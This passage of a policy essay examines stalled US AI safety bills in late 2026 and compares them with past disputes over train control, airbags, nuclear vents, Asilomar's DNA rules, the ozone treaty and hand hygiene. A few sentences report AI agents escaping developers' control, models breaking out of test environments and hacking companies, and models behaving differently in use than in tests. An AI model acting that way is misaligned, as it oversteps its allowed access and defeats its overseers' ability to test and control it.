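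Children's online safety bills give some support to this gloomy view. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that the parties were still divided over preemption and enforcement in broad bills of this kind. Few legislators dispute how much harm social media does to children, though researchers do. Even if Congress agreed about the danger from AI, disputes over preemption and enforcement could stall AI bills too.

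Disagreement about how severe the danger was still mattered in September. Johnson largely deferred to the White House, so Trump's doubts could keep a bill off the House floor even if most members wanted it. At least one politician changed his position because of the warnings. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei had convinced him that development must slow down. Better evidence of danger might not overcome another source of resistance that Kraus describes. Some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and Senator Ted Cruz accused one AI policy nonprofit of promoting standards in line with "Biden-era censorship". Doubt about the danger contributed to the federal stalemate and was strongest among the few people who controlled the agenda. Without that doubt, the disputes over preemption and enforcement would have remained.

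### The bills pending in December

After the midterm elections, members of Congress proposed stronger bills than any they had considered in September. Three members of the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Senator Adam Schiff has announced the MONITOR Act (Targeted News Service, 3 December), and Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues compare the three proposals as they stood on 4 December.

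| Bill | Status | Who tests the models | Main power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised, without Obernolte as a sponsor | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Independent organizations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |

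None of the three overrides stronger state laws, so the sponsors have removed the clause that Bullock and many Democrats objected to, although Sacks and others in the industry have wanted a single national rulebook. Celeste Maloy of Utah, the bill's only Republican sponsor, welcomes the room it leaves for Utah's own safeguards in the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Preserving state laws can evidently appeal to a Republican as well as to Democrats who want stricter rules.

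Several provisions that California dropped have returned in these and other federal proposals. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The bills by Trahan and Schiff rely on outside checking. A bill by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require powerful models to have a "kill switch", much as SB 1047 would have. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) cites AI agents that developers had lost control of, and the announcement of the SAFE AI Act mentions models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. A change in beliefs about the danger has widened the range of laws that politicians are willing to propose, but it hasn't yet produced a law.

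The White House has meanwhile built its own system. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the Super Intelligence Force, which also includes Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, is under the director of national intelligence. Trahan had warned against a similar arrangement, with AI safety "buried inside the national security apparatus". Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's existing reviews of new models. If so, Schiff and Trump now disagree less about whether the government should ever hold back a dangerous model than about whether a statute should govern that decision.

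Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The SAFE AI Act is still a draft that its sponsors have not introduced. Democrats will control the next Congress, so Republican leaders will no longer be able to block votes on bills. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require dozens of Republican votes. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in January, most of its measures would not start until July 2028 because of an 18-month delay.

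## What happened in other industries while the need for a safeguard was disputed?

Most disputes over AI safety measures are only a few years old, and nobody knows how they will end. Similar disputes over American railroads, cars and nuclear plants are now over. In each industry, engineers had a device that worked, and officials who doubted whether to require it had to publish their reasons. Those reasons show what people disagreed about and how much the disagreement mattered.

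### Train control

Positive train control stops a train automatically when the crew fails to. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019), engineers designed it to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, and accidents in which a train runs through a misplaced switch or into a work zone. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't require them.

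The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), the rule that put the requirement for these systems into effect, describes the history of the dispute. Simpler systems had been stopping trains since the 1920s, but they were expensive, and regulators let railroads remove many of them as passenger traffic declined after the Second World War. In August 1969, two commuter trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The next year, the National Transportation Safety Board asked the Federal Railroad Administration, which writes the safety rules, to study whether it could require automatic control. In 1987, after a crash that injured 153 people, the board asked for a requirement.

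In the 1980s the railroads developed digital systems that promised commercial benefits as well as safety, and trials went fairly well. But in 1993 the industry's main association and Burlington Northern, a large freight railroad, stopped supporting them "with little or no public explanation", according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Benefits and Costs of Positive Train Control* (2004). According to the 2010 rule, the main reason was cost.

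The agency told Congress in 1994 that the safety benefits did not justify a requirement. An advisory committee of railroads, unions and suppliers came to a similar conclusion in 1999. The 2004 report put the cost of buying and installing a national system at $2.0 billion to $3.7 billion, and the savings from avoided accidents at $40 million to $96 million a year. The savings would take between 21 and 93 years to cover that cost, not counting maintenance or interest.

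Nobody submitted data to challenge the safety finding, and the argument was about commercial benefits. A consultant hired by the agency estimated that faster and more reliable deliveries would be worth $1.55 billion to $2.5 billion a year to the railroads' customers, but the railroads disputed many of the assumptions. Even if the consultant was right, the railroads would have paid for the system and received less than 6% of the total benefit to society. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, did install a version on parts of its Boston to Washington route between 2000 and 2002, because it wanted to run trains there at up to 150 miles an hour. Train control, like the AI safeguards that pay for themselves, spread first where it helped the buyer's business.

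Congress began to act after an accident in January 2005, when a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a switch set the wrong way and released chlorine gas that killed nine people. In May 2007 a member of the House introduced a bill to require train control, and by August 2008 each chamber had passed a version of it. On 12 September 2008 a commuter train apparently passed a stop signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The president signed the requirement into law 34 days later, with a deadline at the end of 2015. Jerry Ellig of the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, found that the hearings and committee reports on the law contained no analysis of its costs, benefits or alternatives.

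The agency still had to publish such an analysis with its rule. It expected costs of $9.55 billion and safety benefits of $440 million over 20 years, discounting future sums at 7% a year. The ratio of costs to benefits was about 22 to 1, or about 20 to 1 at a discount rate of 3%. The agency valued a life at $6 million. For the benefits to equal the costs at the 7% rate, it would have had to value a life at about $180 million and raise its value for injuries in proportion. It wrote that the costs "would far exceed the benefits" but that it had no choice under the law.

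The two sides kept disagreeing after the law passed, and they also argued about who should pay. In May 2010, Progressive Railroading (2010) reported on a study commissioned by the Chlorine Institute, a group of chemical companies. The study found that the agency "vastly understates" the benefits. The institute feared that railroads would pass much of the cost on to companies that ship chlorine. A month earlier, Progressive Railroading had reported on a study commissioned by the railroads, which found no substantial commercial benefits and warned that the expense could leave less money for other safety technology. Each study supported the financial interest of the group that commissioned it.

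Many railroads could not meet the 2015 deadline. METRO Magazine reports that the deadline moved to 2018, and to 2020 for some railroads. The railroads met the final deadline, according to NTSB (2021). By then, 50 years after it first asked for a study, the board had investigated 154 accidents that train control could have prevented. These accidents killed almost 300 people, or about six a year. Valuing each death at $6 million gives a total of $1.8 billion, less than a fifth of the system's estimated cost over 20 years.

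### Airbags and automatic belts

Car crashes killed far more people than train collisions, including about 46,000 in the United States in 1982. The government had required seatbelts in new cars since the late 1960s, but most people didn't wear them. Officials therefore turned to passive restraints, which work without the passenger doing anything. The two kinds were the airbag and the automatic seatbelt, which is attached to the door and closes around the passenger.

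Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, counts about 60 official notices in which the government imposed, changed, withdrew or restored the requirement. These were the main steps:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1969 | The Transportation Department proposes passive restraints |
| 1972 | It requires them in cars built after August 1975, later moved to 1976 |
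| 1976 | Secretary William Coleman suspends the rule, expecting the public to resist it |
| 1977 | Secretary Brock Adams restores it, starting with large cars in model year 1982 |
| 1981 | Secretary Drew Lewis delays the rule, and the department then withdraws it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court sends the decision back to the department |
| 1984 | Secretary Elizabeth Dole issues a new rule, to cover all new cars by September 1989 |

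Coleman thought the devices were technically and economically feasible, but he was worried by the experience with an earlier device that stopped a car from starting until the driver buckled up. It was so unpopular that in 1974 Congress banned the government from requiring it. A few months after Coleman's decision, his successor looked at the same evidence and made the opposite one. In 1977 the department's traffic safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

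By 1981 the agency doubted that the rule would achieve much, but it had not changed its mind about airbags. It had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. Instead, the companies planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and people could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. The agency could not predict that enough people would keep them attached to justify a cost of about $1 billion.

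The carmakers had helped create the uncertainty that the agency gave as its reason for withdrawing the rule. They chose the cheaper belts, and General Motors and Chrysler then argued that people would use them no more than ordinary ones. In *Safety Sells*, a history of the dispute, Albaum (2005) writes that General Motors expected to avoid most of a $285 million investment if the government dropped the rule promptly. Albaum, a former executive at an insurance company that campaigned for airbags, says he is not neutral.

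Cost and politics also mattered. Sales of American-made cars fell from 8.3 million in 1979 to 6.2 million in 1981, and President Reagan had just taken office promising fewer regulations. When the department proposed delaying the rule for a year, it predicted that this would cause 600 more deaths and 4,300 more serious injuries. It later lowered its estimate to between 75 and 490 deaths, but still put the industry's finances first and went ahead with the delay. Mercedes-Benz had been preparing to put airbags in all its 1982 cars voluntarily, but told the agency that it was reconsidering because of the proposal.

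Insurers, who would pay fewer claims if the rule took effect, commissioned an analysis from the economist William Nordhaus. He calculated that the delay would cost society about five times what it saved, and that abolishing the rule would have a net cost of about $4.5 billion. The agency's most important disagreement with Nordhaus was over how many people would use automatic belts. He assumed 60% would, while the agency thought the figure could be anywhere from 15% to 60%.

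### What the Supreme Court said about uncertainty

The insurer State Farm challenged the withdrawal in court, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled the withdrawal "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without adequate reasons. All nine justices agreed on the main error, which was that the agency had never considered keeping the rule and requiring airbags, even though its doubts were about detachable belts. Justice White wrote in the opinion (published by FindLaw) that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" for nearly a decade and lost.

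The justices split five to four over the belts. The carmakers argued that "substantial uncertainty" about whether a rule will work is enough reason to withdraw it. White partly agreed. He wrote that an agency may decline to issue a safety standard if it is unsure the standard would work, and may withdraw one because of serious uncertainty. But the agency can't just say that the matter is uncertain. It has to explain what evidence exists and how that evidence leads to its decision, and it should generally explain why it is acting before looking for more evidence.

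The agency had surveys showing that 34% of people in Volkswagen Rabbits with manual belts used them, compared with 84% in Rabbits with automatic belts. It pointed out that the cars with automatic belts would not start unless the belt was fastened, and that their buyers had chosen the system. White accepted that the agency could discount the surveys for such reasons, but he thought it had overlooked inertia. Someone who forgets to fasten a manual belt is unprotected, but an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it. The 20% to 50% of drivers who already wore belts some of the time might well leave an automatic belt in place. The lower court had said that the rule would justify its cost if belt use rose by 13 percentage points.

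Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought the agency's explanation was adequate. He said the agency's change of view seemed related to the election of a new president, which he considered a perfectly reasonable basis for reassessing costs and benefits. On his view, voters can change how much uncertainty a government will tolerate, even if the evidence stays the same.

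The ruling gives more protection to an existing rule than to a proposed one, because an agency that withdraws a rule must explain the change more fully than it might have to if it had never acted. In a later case, the U.S. Department of Justice read the ruling as confirming that uncertainty is reason enough to decline to put a safety standard into effect. A similar ruling would help defend an AI testing requirement that was already in place, but it would do little to make an agency issue one.

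The Court did not order the government to require airbags. In July 1984 the new secretary, Elizabeth Dole, announced a compromise (*Statement by Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Hanford Dole*, 1984). Carmakers had to put automatic protection in 10% of new cars from September 1986 and in all of them from September 1989, and earned extra credit for using something other than belts. But the requirement would lapse if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had passed laws requiring people to wear seatbelts. Carmakers had long said such laws would save more lives for less money, and they now had a strong reason to help pass them.

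Almost every state eventually passed some kind of seatbelt law, and the requirement for cars also stayed in place. Another change let carmakers install an airbag for the driver only, with an ordinary belt for the passenger. Albaum reports that news stories about people saved by airbags then created demand for airbags that soon exceeded what the rule required. NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved about 14,000 people by January 2004.

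People who doubted airbags were right about some things. In 1984 the agency had assumed that airbags without seatbelts would cut deaths by 20% to 40%, but they cut drivers' deaths by 14%. Combined with belts, airbags did about as well as expected. Carmakers had also warned about children riding unrestrained in the front seat, and until 1997 passenger airbags probably killed more children under 13 than they saved. Two decades of argument didn't solve that problem, and most of the fixes came after airbags were in millions of cars and investigators could study the deaths.

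### Filtered vents

In a severe nuclear accident, steam and hydrogen can build up inside the containment, the strong structure around the reactor, until it fails. Operators can open a vent to lower the pressure, but this releases radioactive gas. A filtered vent passes the gas through water, sand or another material that traps much of the radioactivity. At Fukushima in March 2011, operators struggled to open unfiltered vents, and hydrogen explosions followed.

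The United States had 31 reactors with similar containments. In 2012, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered their owners to install more reliable vents, and its staff then considered whether to go further. The NRC describes options that included keeping that order, making the vents work in a severe accident, and adding filters. The staff recommended filters. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents* quotes them as saying that filters would provide "the most regulatory certainty and the timeliest implementation".

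The industry and the NRC's own advisory committee on reactor safety preferred a performance-based approach, in which each plant would have to limit releases but could choose how. One way was to spray or flood the containment with water, which traps radioactive particles. *NRC Staff Recommends Filters for BWR Mark I and II Vents* (Kearney, 2012) reports that the staff thought this approach would work but take too long. So the experts largely agreed that plants could reduce releases, but disagreed about whether they needed a particular device to do it.

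In March 2013 the five commissioners voted four to one against ordering filters. According to Common Dreams' *Nuclear Regulator Majority Vote Disregards Agency Staff Safety Recommendation* (2013), only the chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, supported the staff's recommendation. But three of the other four favored pursuing a filtering strategy through the slower process of writing a new rule, according to the campaign group Beyond Nuclear. ENR's *NRC Moves on a Post-Fukushima Recommendation* reports that the commissioners required vents that would work in a severe accident and gave the staff a year to study filtering.

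The commission's decision had looked like a vote to wait for more analysis, but in 2014 the commission refused to reconsider it. The next year the staff concluded that a filtering rule was "not necessary", according to the campaign group TMIA, and the commission dropped the idea.

Filtered vents were modestly priced by the industry's standards. Power Magazine reports an NRC estimate of up to $15 million per vent and other estimates of $30 million or more. At $15 million to $30 million each, vents for all 31 reactors would cost $465 million to $930 million. Industry lawyers told the magazine that reports of the industry's opposition to filters were incorrect, but TMIA says the industry vehemently opposed them because of cost and possible unintended consequences. Both accounts may be partly true, since a company can accept the goal of filtering and still fight an order to buy a filter.

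A legal test made the cost matter more. Unless a change is needed for what the NRC calls adequate protection, the agency can require it at an existing plant only if it substantially increases safety and the benefits justify the cost. The staff thought filters passed this test, describing them as a "cost-benefited substantial safety enhancement" (quoted in Beyond Nuclear, 2014). But their case depended partly on benefits that are hard to price, such as having another layer of protection if the others fail.

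Such a calculation depends heavily on the chance of an accident. Suppose a reactor has 20 years left to run and a 1 in 50,000 chance of a severe accident each year. A $15 million filter is then worth buying only if it would prevent at least $37.5 billion of damage in that accident. If the chance is 1 in 3,000, it needs to prevent only $2.25 billion. Engineers get estimates like the lower one by adding up the chances of the different ways a particular plant could fail. The higher one is close to the historical rate, since the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years by 2011 and at least five had suffered severe core damage. Neither method is clearly right, because those five reactors differed in design and operation from many of the others.

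Several European countries, including Sweden, France and Germany, introduced filtered vents long before Fukushima, after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Sweden decided in the 1980s that a severe accident must not contaminate large areas of land for a long time, and limited the permitted release to about 0.1% of the radioactive cesium in a reactor core. This rule assumes that an accident has happened, so the probability of one matters much less. A Swedish and an American engineer could therefore agree on every fact about a filter and still give their governments different advice.

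The rules probably weren't the only reason for the difference. One Swedish plant, Barsebäck, stood across a narrow strait from Copenhagen, and fallout from Chernobyl had reached much of Europe. People who live with such a danger may fear it more and therefore choose stricter rules. If so, beliefs about severity still influenced the outcome, but years earlier, when governments decided what test a safeguard would have to pass.

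### Did accidents change the evidence or only the politics?

The three disputes were mostly about whether a measure was worth its cost or would do enough good. Hardly anyone denied that train collisions, car crashes and reactor meltdowns were serious.

| | Train control | Airbags and automatic belts | Filtered vents in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main doubt | Safety benefits were far below the cost | People might detach the belts | Other methods might do as well |
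| What ended the dispute | A law passed after a crash | A court ruling, a compromise and public demand | The commission dropped the proposed rule |
| Outcome | Required and installed | Required and installed | Not required |
| Time taken | 50 years from the first request | 20 years from the first proposal | About 4 years after Fukushima |

Better agreement about the danger would probably not have brought train control much sooner, because the regulator itself estimated the costs at 20 times the benefits. Agreement might have helped more with airbags. If the agency had accepted Nordhaus's estimate of belt use in 1981, its own analysis would have supported the rule. A government determined to cut regulation might have found another reason to reject it, but would have had more trouble defending that reason in court. The vents would likely have been required, but disagreement about their effectiveness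 seems to have led to a study instead.

The Chatsworth crash changed the politics of train control but hardly changed the evidence on its costs and benefits. After the crash, the agency valued the avoided accidents at $42 million to $45 million a year, near the bottom of the range it had given in 2004. The methods differed somewhat, but the new figures were no basis for concluding that the system, which had failed the cost-benefit test, now passed it. Congress was not bound by that test and could decide that people should not die in accidents that engineers knew how to prevent.

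The timing of the crash also helped, because both chambers had already passed versions of the bill and the four largest railroads had settled on the same core technology. The 1969 collision at Darien involved the same kind of failure but led only to a request for a study. It killed fewer people, but it also happened before there was a modern system ready to install or a bill ready to pass. An accident seems to help the adoption of a safeguard most when people have already designed and tested it and drafted the law requiring it.

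The number of deaths a safety measure could prevent was a poor guide to whether the government would require it. Tens of thousands of people died on the roads every year, but in separate crashes that seldom made national news, and no single accident determined whether airbags were required. Albaum notes that the public's growing interest in car safety around 1980 did not come from a change in the number of deaths. In 1980, NHTSA expected its rule requiring passive restraints such as airbags to save about 9,000 lives a year. The government withdrew the rule, which would have cost about $1 billion, and later required a train control system that cost almost ten times as much to prevent accidents that killed about six people a year.

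Fukushima provided new evidence that operators might be unable to open a vent when they most needed to, and that several reactors could fail together. The NRC responded by requiring vents that would work under those conditions. The accident gave less direct support to filters, because the most obvious failure was that the vents didn't open in time. It also happened in another country, so American politicians were under less pressure than they were after Chatsworth.

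### Why AI may not follow the same course

These industries had accident and other safety data, and nobody has comparable figures for the worst AI risks. The NTSB could list 154 collisions and derailments, and the railroad agency could work out what each had cost. NHTSA could count how many drivers wore their belts. Nuclear engineers had few accidents to study, but they had decades of data on the pumps, valves and power supplies whose failure could cause one.

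A lack of good data could hurt or help a proposed safeguard. Good data worked against train control for decades because it showed that few people were dying. Without such data, an agency could not reject a safeguard as confidently, but it would also struggle to show a court the connection between the facts and its decision that the Supreme Court required in State Farm. A legislature is freer to act under uncertainty than an agency that has to pass a cost-benefit test, as Congress showed after Chatsworth.

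Engineers had also shown, at least under test conditions, that train control systems stopped trains and that airbags inflated. Some AI measures, such as a duty to report incidents, are as straightforward. Testing before release is not, because a model may behave differently in use than it did in the tests. Disagreement about effectiveness may therefore be a larger obstacle for AI testing than it was for train control.

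Railroads could still be made safer after Chatsworth, but the worst AI accidents might leave no opportunity to add safeguards afterward. Smaller incidents could have the same political effect with less harm. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in 2026 led companies to change their practices within weeks, but it had not produced a federal law by early December, perhaps partly because nobody died and no bill was as close to passage as the train control bill had been.

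Foreign competition further weakens the comparison with AI. A foreign carmaker had to obey the same airbag rule to sell cars in the United States, and a railroad can't move its tracks abroad. But an AI developer in another country can train a dangerous model without selling anything to Americans.

AI also changes faster than railroads. Railroads took 12 years to install train control after Congress required it, and their trains still ran on the same tracks when they finished. A frontier AI model is out of date within months, so a requirement for a particular test or filter could be obsolete before it took effect. A rule that sets a result, like Sweden's limit on radioactive releases, might last longer if regulators could measure that result.

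These three cases are also not typical of safeguards. They left long records because people fought over them for years. Companies adopt many cheap or plainly useful measures without a hearing or a lawsuit, and historians seldom write about those measures. Looking only at famous disputes therefore makes disagreement seem a more common obstacle than it is.

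## When have safeguards been adopted without agreement, or neglected despite it?

In the 1970s biologists restricted their own experiments while they were still arguing about the danger, and in 1987 governments limited ozone-destroying chemicals before scientists had explained the ozone hole over Antarctica. By contrast, hardly any doctor disputes that clean hands protect patients, yet staff in many hospitals skip hand cleaning more than half the time. These cases are evidence that disagreement is not the main obstacle to adopting safety measures.

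### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991).

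By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. It also asked them not to link DNA from animal viruses to other viruses or to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria carry and sometimes exchange.

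The committee could not enforce its request for a pause, but *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) finds that every scientist observed it, including some who disagreed with it. Under the unilateralist's curse model, one confident dissenter should have been enough to break the pause, and the field was competitive. But biologists get credit for a discovery by publishing it, so to get credit for work that broke the pause, they would have had to announce it to the colleagues who had asked for restraint. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a model it never describes publicly. The pause was also short, at about seven months.

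In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They did not settle how dangerous the work was. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) said that participants might assess the risks differently but that "few, if any, believe that this methodology is free from any risk". It proposed matching the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk.

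| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that don't normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, inward air flow, organisms that survive poorly outside the laboratory |
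| High | Extending the antibiotic resistance of a very virulent human pathogen | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened organisms |

Even the best laboratories had to postpone some experiments, including copying genes for toxins and growing more than ten liters of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

The grading limited the burden of the rules for most people. A biologist who thought the scare was exaggerated could often carry on after buying a safety cabinet. Using the weakened organisms also reduced the burden, because it allowed researchers to work in simpler laboratories. The British biologist Sydney Brenner had promoted the idea of bacteria and viruses that could not survive if they escaped, and Berg and colleagues expected these to make experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude".

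### Objections from both sides

On the last morning, a large majority of participants approved the organizers' statement, and four or five voted against it. Fredrickson's account suggests that the opponents had different reasons. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 request but now wanted to end the pause without the categorical restrictions that one panel proposed. Joshua Lederberg feared that the recommendations would become legislation. Stanley Cohen refused to support a text without seeing its wording.

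Others thought the rules were too weak. Andrew Lewis, a government virologist, wrote a one-man minority report asking that work with animal viruses wait for safer organisms, and the rest of the panel moved towards this position the next day. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely alone and that the public had to take part.

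Fear of outside control helped the majority hold together. On the evening before the vote, lawyers told the scientists about negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their laboratories. Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to show that they could finish what they had begun. Some may therefore have voted for the rules because they expected something worse otherwise.

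The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research in the United States, adopted the statement as interim rules. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. These combined four levels of laboratory, P1 to P4, with three levels of biological containment, as Talbot describes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. P1 work needed roughly what any hospital laboratory had, while P4 work was done through glove ports in an airtight cabinet. A laboratory that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants, so the NIH did not have to convince skeptics like Watson that the danger was real.

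Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time and so had a stake in how these events were portrayed, preferred guidelines to a law because the agency could revise them more easily. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency paying for most of the research should not also regulate it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

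Disagreement did stop Congress from making the recombinant DNA safeguards federal law. Members introduced 16 bills in 1977, several of which would have extended the safeguards to private companies. Talbot reports great disagreement over the bills' provisions, and none reached the floor of either chamber. The safeguards still became working practice in publicly funded laboratories, and *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that most companies decided to follow them voluntarily.

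Some cities acted on their own. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents with no background in the subject studied it. The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few additions. Scheffler argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) that biotechnology companies came to welcome such local rules because they and their investors found a known rule easier to plan around than a possible public outcry. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules.

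### How the rules came down

The key evidence was about *E. coli* K-12, the bacterial strain that scientists used in about 80% of recombinant DNA studies. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. The NIH lowered many containment requirements in December 1978, lowered them again for K-12 in January 1980, and exempted K-12 experiments in July 1981.

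David Baltimore, who had helped organize Asilomar, and a colleague proposed going further and making the guidelines voluntary. The NIH committee discussed their proposal in April 1981, shortly before the K-12 exemption. In February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 for a version that simplified the guidelines but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH money. Each change required public notice, at least 30 days for comment and an open meeting. This meant the rules could not be loosened quietly, but it was also slow, and the first real loosening came 18 months after the Falmouth workshop.

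People still disagree about whether Asilomar was a success. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* describes three views of it: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, and an elitist exercise that excluded the public. No epidemic followed, but if K-12 was harmless all along, none would have followed without the rules either. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that people can adopt safeguards while they disagree, but we can't learn much from it about how well those safeguards would have worked against a real danger.

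### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Committees of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual ozone loss at about 16% in 1979 but only 2% to 4% in 1984. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. Some researchers blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suspected shifting winds or the solar cycle.

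Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still sampling the air over Antarctica. The results linking the ozone hole to chlorine came about two weeks later. The treaty required developed countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

The scientific disagreement over CFCs was narrower than the one over AI. By 1987 few atmospheric scientists doubted that CFCs would eventually destroy some ozone, and the debate was mainly about how much, how soon and whether the loss had already begun. The estimated benefits of cutting CFCs were also so much larger than the costs that these questions mattered little to the decision. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that unilateral US cuts would bring the country about $1.4 trillion in long-run benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at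 a cost of $21 billion. Even if the agency had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, they would still have exceeded the costs. On those figures, the United States would gain from acting whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

Producers had commercial reasons to accept a treaty. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while European companies had faced weaker limits. DuPont, the largest producer, publicly supported an international limit in 1986. It could expect more American rules anyway, and a treaty would also bind its foreign competitors. DuPont had also said it could develop substitutes in about five years if customers had a reason to pay for them. CFCs were cheap and many companies made them, so a forced switch to newer, more expensive chemicals could suit a company with a large research budget.

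DuPont accepted a limit on CFCs while it still disputed the case for going further. In early March 1988, months after the Montreal Protocol was signed, DuPont's chairman told US senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. Later that month, a scientific panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and this evidence led the company to promise to stop making CFCs altogether. Many of the substitutes for CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

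The trade provisions reversed the usual advantage of staying out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later to stop importing products such as refrigerators that contained them. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer places to sell. Countries also did not have to worry about going first, because the treaty took effect only once it had been ratified by at least eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption.

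Finally, governments agreed to reassess the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, with advice from expert panels. A qualified majority could tighten the cuts on chemicals already covered, and the change would bind every member without a new round of ratification. Skeptical governments that hoped the limits would go no further could therefore sign the same treaty in 1987 as worried governments that expected tighter limits. The members did tighten the limits, agreeing in 1990 to phase out the main CFCs by 2000 and in 1992 to move the date for developed countries to 1996.

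### Clean hands

*Hand Hygiene Compliance and Associated Factors among Healthcare Workers in Ethiopia* cites an estimate that health workers' hands cause roughly half of the infections patients pick up during care. The World Health Organization (WHO) asks staff to clean their hands at five moments, including before and after touching a patient. *Health Care Workers' Adherence to Hand Hygiene Guidelines in Emergency Surgical Room* reports that staff in studies from 1981 to 2000 did so 40% of the time on average, with individual studies ranging from 5% to 81%. Its own observers found 41.3%. *Hand hygiene practice compliance among healthcare workers in a tertiary healthcare hospital* found 30% in Kathmandu.

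Staff tend to follow rules better when they know they are being watched, so ordinary inspections may overstate compliance. El-Saed, Alshamrani and colleagues (2019), in *Abstracts from the 5th International Conference on Prevention & Infection Control*, describe a hospital in Riyadh that hired trained observers to watch 502 workers in secret. The workers missed 54.1% of 5,680 occasions to clean their hands.

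*Understanding Healthcare Workers Self-Reported Practices, Knowledge and Attitude about Hand Hygiene* reports that 73% of the health workers questioned in rural India named lack of time as an obstacle to hand hygiene, 71% an irregular water supply and 65% having nowhere to wash. There is some doubt about effectiveness, since 44% also named a lack of scientific information about how much hand hygiene reduces infections. More of them named practical obstacles, but people asked to explain their own lapses may prefer to blame their circumstances.

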